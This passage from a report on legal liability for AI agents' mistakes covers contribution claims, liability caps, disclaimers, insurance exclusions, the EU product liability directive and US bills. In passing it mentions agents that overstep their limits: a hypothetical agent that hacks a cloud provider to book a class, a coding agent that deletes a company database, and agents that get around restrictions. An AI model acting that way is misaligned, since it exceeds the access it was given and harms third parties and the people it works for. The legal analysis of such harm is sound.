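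The baker bears €20,000 and can recover €80,000. Under English law each defendant is liable for the whole €80,000, so the baker can collect it all from the firm. The firm can then use the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 to claim the provider's €30,000 share. If the provider has gone bankrupt, the firm loses that €30,000, whereas in American states that make each defendant pay only its own share, the baker would lose it.

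A firm can claim contribution only from someone who is also liable to the victim. The spoiled stock is damaged property, so the provider may well have owed the baker a duty of care. If the agent had instead sent a false delivery notice that cost the baker €100,000 without damaging any property, the provider might not have been liable to the baker in negligence. If so, the firm could recover from the provider only under their contract.

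### How a cap moves the loss

That contract may leave the firm to pay most of the provider's share. For example, it might cap the provider's total liability, including for contribution claims, at the previous year's fees of €6,000. The 1978 Act leaves such terms in force.

| Party | Share of blame | Final cost without a cap | Final cost with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-storage firm (deployer) | 50% | €50,000 | €74,000 |
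| System provider | 30% | €30,000 | €6,000 |
| Baker (user) | 20% | €20,000 | €20,000 |

The firm now pays €24,000 of the provider's €30,000 share. The result also depends on whom the baker sues. The baker never agreed to the cap and could claim the full €80,000 from the provider, which would then recover €50,000 from the firm and bear its full €30,000 share. Suppliers can avoid this outcome by making customers promise to reimburse them for claims by outsiders.

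A&O Shearman calls companies in this position the "squeezed middle" because they are liable to their customers but can't pass that liability on to their suppliers. The provider may be in the same position if its own contract with the model's developer contains a similar cap.

Developers' published terms in 2025 followed this pattern. OpenAI told individual users not to treat its models' answers as a sole source of truth, and capped its liability to them at the greater of $100 or what they had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to defend business customers against claims that the service infringed intellectual property, but made no similar promise about a wrong refund or a deleted database. Their general liability caps for businesses were also based on twelve months' fees.

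A small hotel is unlikely to change those terms, but it may be able to negotiate with the smaller company that builds its agent. A higher liability cap for mistaken payments and lost data would be worth more than a general promise of accuracy. The hotel should also ask for access to the logs and notice before the model changes. IMDA's group suggests that a company that reviews its agent's purchases once a week would also find it useful to have a right to reverse any purchase within the week.

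### Limits on disclaimers

A warning that an agent may be wrong can help show that a business took care, as it did in the Hangzhou case. A disclaimer is meant to remove liability even if the business was careless. Under England's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, courts can disregard unreasonable disclaimers and caps on liability, and a business can never exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

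In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), an error in software supplied by ICL led a council to overestimate its population and set its local tax too low. The council claimed about £1.3 million, but ICL's standard terms limited its liability to £100,000. The courts held that this cap failed the test of reasonableness, partly because ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap at roughly the contract price between two experienced companies that had negotiated their deal. The cold-storage firm's chances of defeating the €6,000 cap would therefore depend on whether it could have negotiated a higher cap, and on which side could more easily have insured the risk. The firm might not be able to use the Act at all if the law of another country, such as the provider's, governs the contract.

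Consumers have more protection. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business can't exclude its duty to provide a service with reasonable care, or limit its liability for breaking that duty to less than the price. Other unfair terms don't bind the consumer. German law is stricter with standard terms. They can't exclude liability for gross negligence, and German courts apply much the same rule between businesses. American courts generally enforce liability caps between companies, although many won't enforce them after gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

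Singapore also limits disclaimers by statute, but IMDA's group worried that if every company in the chain disclaimed responsibility, users would bear all the risk. It thought developers should not advertise an agent as reliable and then rely on a sweeping disclaimer when it fails. Courts can already reject such a disclaimer under the reasonableness test, though a consumer with a small loss will rarely go to court.

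### Who insures an agent's mistakes

General liability insurance would probably not cover the cold-storage firm's €74,000, because it covers injury and property damage to others but usually excludes goods in the insured business's own care. The firm would normally need separate warehouse legal liability cover for the baker's stock. Errors and omissions insurance covers clients' financial losses from bad professional work, and cyber insurance covers hacking and lost data. Insurers wrote most of these policies before businesses used language-model agents.

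Many insurance policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this silence could leave claims in dispute, and that the market is split on coverage and has no clear standard. Silence may still be better for the deployer than an exclusion, because courts usually interpret unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it.

Insurance exclusions for AI are becoming more common. Verisk, which drafts standard forms that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. They apply to systems that are trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code, which easily covers language-model agents. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a broader exclusion in management and professional policies for claims connected with any actual or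 alleged use of AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November 2026 exclusions were spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies, and that most businesses had not checked theirs.

In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the new wording. The phrase "arising out of" is likely to cause trouble because many American courts interpret it in a policy as requiring only a loose causal connection. Suppose a hotel receptionist reads an agent's correct summary of the refund terms and then misquotes it to a guest. The mistake is human, but an insurer could argue that the claim arose out of AI. The hotel might also have to make conflicting arguments, telling the guest's lawyers that the provider's software was to blame and its insurer that the receptionist was.

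John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by selling cover, but the warning is reasonable because nearly every office program contains some AI, and an exclusion for any use of it could remove much of the protection a business thought it had bought.

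Other insurers sell cover for the excluded risks. In 2025 the startup Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy covering losses from AI systems that perform worse than they did when Armilla assessed them. If a chatbot was right 95% of the time at the assessment and still is, the policy may not cover the deployer when one of its wrong answers misleads a customer. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, announced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026.

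Insurers can also demand precautions. Yao suggests lower premiums for agents that ask before risky actions and keep proper logs, since insurance could otherwise make deployers less careful. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco startup that raised $10 million, plans to intervene more directly. It would monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor would then have a strong reason to prevent losses, but it would also control much of the evidence about whether it had to pay for them, so a deployer that buys such a policy should keep its own copy of the log.

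## Liability without fault

An agent may do harm even if every company behind it takes reasonable care. Negligence law then leaves the loss with whoever suffers it. This could happen in IMDA's hypothetical case, in which an agent hacks a cloud provider to book a midnight class.

Strict liability would make a company pay without proof of carelessness. Under product liability, the victim must still show that the product was defective, but liability for dangerous activities doesn't require this. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner's reservoir burst and flooded a neighbour's mine, and the House of Lords held the owner liable although he hadn't been careless himself. Some members of IMDA's group compared the escaping water to an agent that leaves its task, but others doubted that an agent is dangerous in the same sense.

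### Which losses the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products launched on 9 December under neither law. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date.

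Software now counts as a product under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The developer of a defective model inside an agent may also be liable, as the maker of a component. Free, open-source software supplied outside commerce is exempt, so a system provider that builds on it is solely liable for its defects.

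Only human beings can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage: death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't purely for professional use, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. They can also recover financial losses that result from this damage, such as lost wages. Financial losses and breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves.

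| Event | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A home assistant deletes a family's only copies of its photos | Yes, if a defect caused it | Private data |
| The same assistant deletes a wedding photographer's pictures | No | Professional data |
| A coding agent deletes PocketOS's database | No | The victim is a company |
| An agent switches off the freezer holding a baker's stock | No | Property purely for business use |
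| A chatbot misstates a hotel's refund terms | No | Purely financial loss |
| An agent cancels an operation and the patient gets worse | Yes, if a defect caused it | Personal injury |
| An agent exposes documents and thieves use them | No | Leaked data and purely financial loss |

The directive therefore does not cover most of the failures that worry deployers. Even the family has no financial loss if it can restore the photos from a free backup.

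Harmful advice is a harder case, because the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had mistakenly printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer whose chatbot recommended a dangerous dose to a patient would rely on that case. The patient would answer that the software was defective because it composed the advice itself. The patient has the better argument, but no court has settled the point.

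### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, which other products it would work with, and whether it can learn after release. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that it took care, or by giving a warning alone. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

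A harmful mistake still doesn't prove a defect. If an agent handles 99,999 jobs in 100,000 safely, a court has to decide whether the public is entitled to expect greater safety. To do so, it may have to weigh the same factors as in negligence, such as what a safer design would have cost. Courts in most American states already do something similar when a claimant challenges a product's design. The family with the deleted photos would do better to argue about the particular act than about the agent's overall reliability, since nobody expects an assistant to erase a folder when asked to tidy it.

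The recitals allow a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This rule suits goods such as pacemakers, but it could also help people harmed by an agent if another victim has already proved that the same version is defective.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. A company that can still update its agent after release still controls it, so the company has to keep up with new research. This defence leaves part of the gap in negligence open, though member states can remove it for some products. The defence will be hard to use for agents that get around restrictions, because researchers and companies have already published examples of this behaviour.

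Neither a contract nor national law can limit the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The system provider's €6,000 cap in the freezer example would therefore not bind an injured consumer, although it could still limit what the provider owed another company.

### How the directive helps with proof

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive makes this easier in several stages:

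1. A claimant with a plausible case can get an order for relevant evidence, including documents that the defendant has to compile. The court can protect trade secrets.
2. If the defendant withholds that evidence, the court presumes a defect. It does the same if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. A failure to keep legally required logs can count.
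3. If there was a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
4. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. Suppose the photo assistant's log shows a command to delete the wrong folder, but nobody can explain why the model issued it. The family doesn't have to explain the model's workings or how those workings make the case hard to prove. It can argue that a defect is the likely explanation, and the provider then has to show otherwise.

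The last stage will matter most in countries such as Germany, where judges ordinarily have to be almost certain of a fact. It will change less in Ireland, where a probability above 50% is already enough.

### When a deployer counts as the manufacturer

The directive doesn't make a hotel liable merely for buying a finished agent and using it as intended. But a business that develops software for its own use is a manufacturer, so a hotel whose engineers build its agent has no supplier to bear the manufacturer's liability in its place. A hotel that puts its own name on a supplier's agent may also count as the manufacturer if it presents itself as the maker. Naming the supplier on the screen would make that less likely.

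A deployer can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then putting it into service. Product safety rules may define which changes are substantial. If they don't, a change must meet both of these conditions:

- it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee
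- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Adding refund terms to a booking agent's instructions would not qualify, but connecting the agent to the hotel's sauna probably would, because it would create a risk of burns that reservation software did not have before. If the system provider had approved the connection, rather than merely leaving it technically possible, the change would be within the provider's control and the provider would remain responsible.

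It is less clear whether switching off an approval step makes the hotel a manufacturer. The change makes the agent riskier, but a supplier that includes the switch has probably foreseen its use. The hotel should ask what the supplier's risk assessment covers before changing such settings. If the hotel does become a manufacturer, it can still avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part its change didn't affect.

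### National law and the withdrawn directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a state misses the deadline, victims there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The state's courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and victims may have a claim against the state.

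The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. It could have helped people with claims against deployers, including some for financial loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims over misquoted refunds and deleted business records therefore still depend mainly on national contract and fault law.

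### Where fault remains the rule

According to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, China's Supreme People's Court told courts in its opinions of 7 September 2026 to apply ordinary fault liability, under Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code, unless existing law provides otherwise. To decide whether a defendant was at fault, judges consider the AI system's autonomy, transparency and potential risks, the defendant's precautions, and how far the defendant could foresee and control the danger.

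The court's stated reason was that heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young. The opinions guide judges and don't create new law, but they carry great weight in practice. They are consistent with the Hangzhou judgment, in which the chatbot's owner won because it had taken reasonable care. They don't override statutes that impose strict liability, including China's rules on defective products, so the maker of a dangerous household robot could still be liable without fault.

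In England, strict product liability probably applies to AI mainly when the AI is part of a physical object. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that a smart fridge may fall under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but that standalone software is unlikely to. The Act covers electricity, but the taskforce rejected the argument that an AI system counts as electricity merely because its outputs travel as electrical signals. If the photo assistant were an app bought from an English shop, the family would have to rely on contract or negligence. Singapore's product liability law is even narrower, and IMDA's group cautioned against expanding it without further study.

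American courts are deciding case by case whether AI is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed but did not decide the claim. American product liability generally excludes purely financial loss, so it would be little help to a guest who relied on a false price.

### Proposals in the United States

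*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules. It quotes Weil's warning that an agent could do something that would be criminal if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The warning is right if every company was careful, and largely right about the main federal hacking statute, which requires intent. A careless company may still be liable in negligence.

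Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in the U.S. Senate as *S. 2937* (2025). Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) lists the bill's four grounds for suing a developer: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect.

Deployers would face liability in fewer situations. According to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a deployer would count as a developer if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. A deployer could also have to stand in for a developer that is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. The deployer could then seek repayment from the developer, but a claim against a bankrupt company is worth little. If the developer is in court and solvent,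 the judge would dismiss from the case a deployer that had neither substantially modified the system nor intentionally misused it.

The bill also defines "developer" broadly, as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system, so a hotel that commissions an agent and owns it could qualify. But deployers would gain some protection from their suppliers, because courts could not enforce contract terms that unreasonably limit liability for harm from AI.

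*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had also introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking statute. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. The fullest account of the bill is in Chinese, in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

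This bill would fill part of the gap in criminal law, but it wouldn't impose strict liability. A concierge firm with no idea that its booking agent might break into a server would probably not be liable under the bill's test for operators. That would change if the firm had seen earlier break-ins in the logs and left the agent running. The bill's prospects are uncertain, since Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's stance conflicts with that of much of the Republican party and the White House.

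Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would go further. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Of the proposals in Congress, it comes closest to covering the midnight hack.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, summarises its model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would impose strict liability only on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and only for catastrophes. These include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, from one event or over twelve months. Deployers would be exempt, and developers couldn't use contracts to shift the cost to them.

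An ordinary failure would rarely reach those thresholds alone. But if one model's flaw destroyed $100,000 of property at each of 10,000 businesses in a year, the total would be $1 billion. The case could then depend on whether deleted data counts as property.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Proof of fault | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in limited situations | Not for every ground | Introduced on 29 September 2025; with the Senate Judiciary Committee |
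| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents that hack | Required | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Not required | Draft released on 7 October 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Developers of the most powerful models | Not required | Model text published in July 2026 |

Bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when its two-year term ends, will lapse unless their sponsors reintroduce them.

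Other drafts would still require fault but define a federal duty of care. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) describes one that would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI firms and override state AI laws.

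### Whether strict liability would be better

To illustrate the argument from compensation, suppose a system provider's agents handle a million bookings a year and, despite every worthwhile precaution, ten bookings each cause a stranger €50,000 of harm. Under negligence, those ten people lose €50,000 each, whereas under strict liability the provider pays the €500,000, which it could recover by charging 50 cents more per booking.

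The Future of Life Institute also argues for strict liability on the grounds that victims can't prove carelessness when only the developer has the records of design and training. Under strict liability, victims don't have to show what the company should have done differently. They must still prove causation and, under product liability, a defect, which is why the EU added its presumptions.

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that a negligence rule encourages companies to be careful but doesn't stop a careful company from doing too much of something risky. Suppose a hotel earns €1 from each job it gives an agent, and even with sensible precautions each job costs strangers an average of €2. Under negligence the hotel owes nothing, so it keeps using the agent. Under strict liability it would lose €1 per job, so it would go back to using staff or ordinary software.

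Some of IMDA's group worried that liability would have no clear limit. Unlike a dynamite blast, which damages what is nearby, an agent's mistake can spread through systems its maker has never heard of. Clyde & Co add that one defect in a widely used model could harm thousands of users at once. An insurer can plan for ten unrelated accidents a year more easily than for 10,000 on the same afternoon, so the extra 50 cents may be far too little. Some firms would respond by staying out of the market.

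Others in the group objected that strict liability treats companies that test their agents the same as those that don't. This is only partly true. If a careful company's agents cause two accidents a year and a careless rival's cause ten similar ones, the careful company pays a fifth as much in damages. The objection is stronger if insurers charge both companies the same premium, or if extra care does little to prevent accidents.

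Users might also become careless if someone else always paid. The EU directive addresses this by letting courts reduce compensation when the injured person was at fault, for example by not installing a safety update. But when a careless user's agent injures a stranger, the stranger can still recover in full from the manufacturer, which would then have to pursue the user under national law.

The comparison with explosives is weak for most deployers. Under the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it isn't in common use. Using an agent to book hotel rooms doesn't meet that test. The Future of Life Institute's proposal is more plausible because it applies only to catastrophes and to the developers of the most powerful models.

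### Caps, narrower rules and shifted burdens

A cap would make strict liability easier to insure. The 1985 directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items, provided the cap was at least 70 million ECU, the currency unit that preceded the euro. The new directive abolishes such caps because they leave some victims without full compensation. IMDA's group also discussed limiting liability by how far removed the harm is from the agent. A "one-hop" limit might let the cloud provider whose servers the agent hacked recover damages, but not the people whose identities criminals later stole.

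Restricting strict liability to high-risk uses would spare most ordinary businesses, but it might not cover the midnight hack, since signing up for a class is hardly a high-risk use. The danger came from an agent with an open browser and nobody awake to supervise it. A legislator who chose this compromise would do better to define risk by what an agent can access than by the task its user gives it.

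The group also considered covering only agents that businesses supply to consumers. That would cover Alice's assistant but not the cold-storage agent that spoiled the baker's stock, even though a small bakery may have no more bargaining power than Alice.

Another option is for one company to pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Britain chose this approach for self-driving cars in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the car's insurer pay first. It works for cars because each has an insurer that the victim can identify. Agents have no such insurer, so lawmakers would have to choose which company pays first and require it to carry insurance.

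Shifting the burden of proof would change less. A court could presume that a deployer was careless when its agent harmed someone, and let the deployer rebut this with its tests, permissions and logs. That suits most everyday failures, because the deployer has the evidence and careful companies can still win. But in the kind of case Shavell describes, if the hotel proved it had taken every sensible precaution, the strangers would still bear the €2 that each job costs them.
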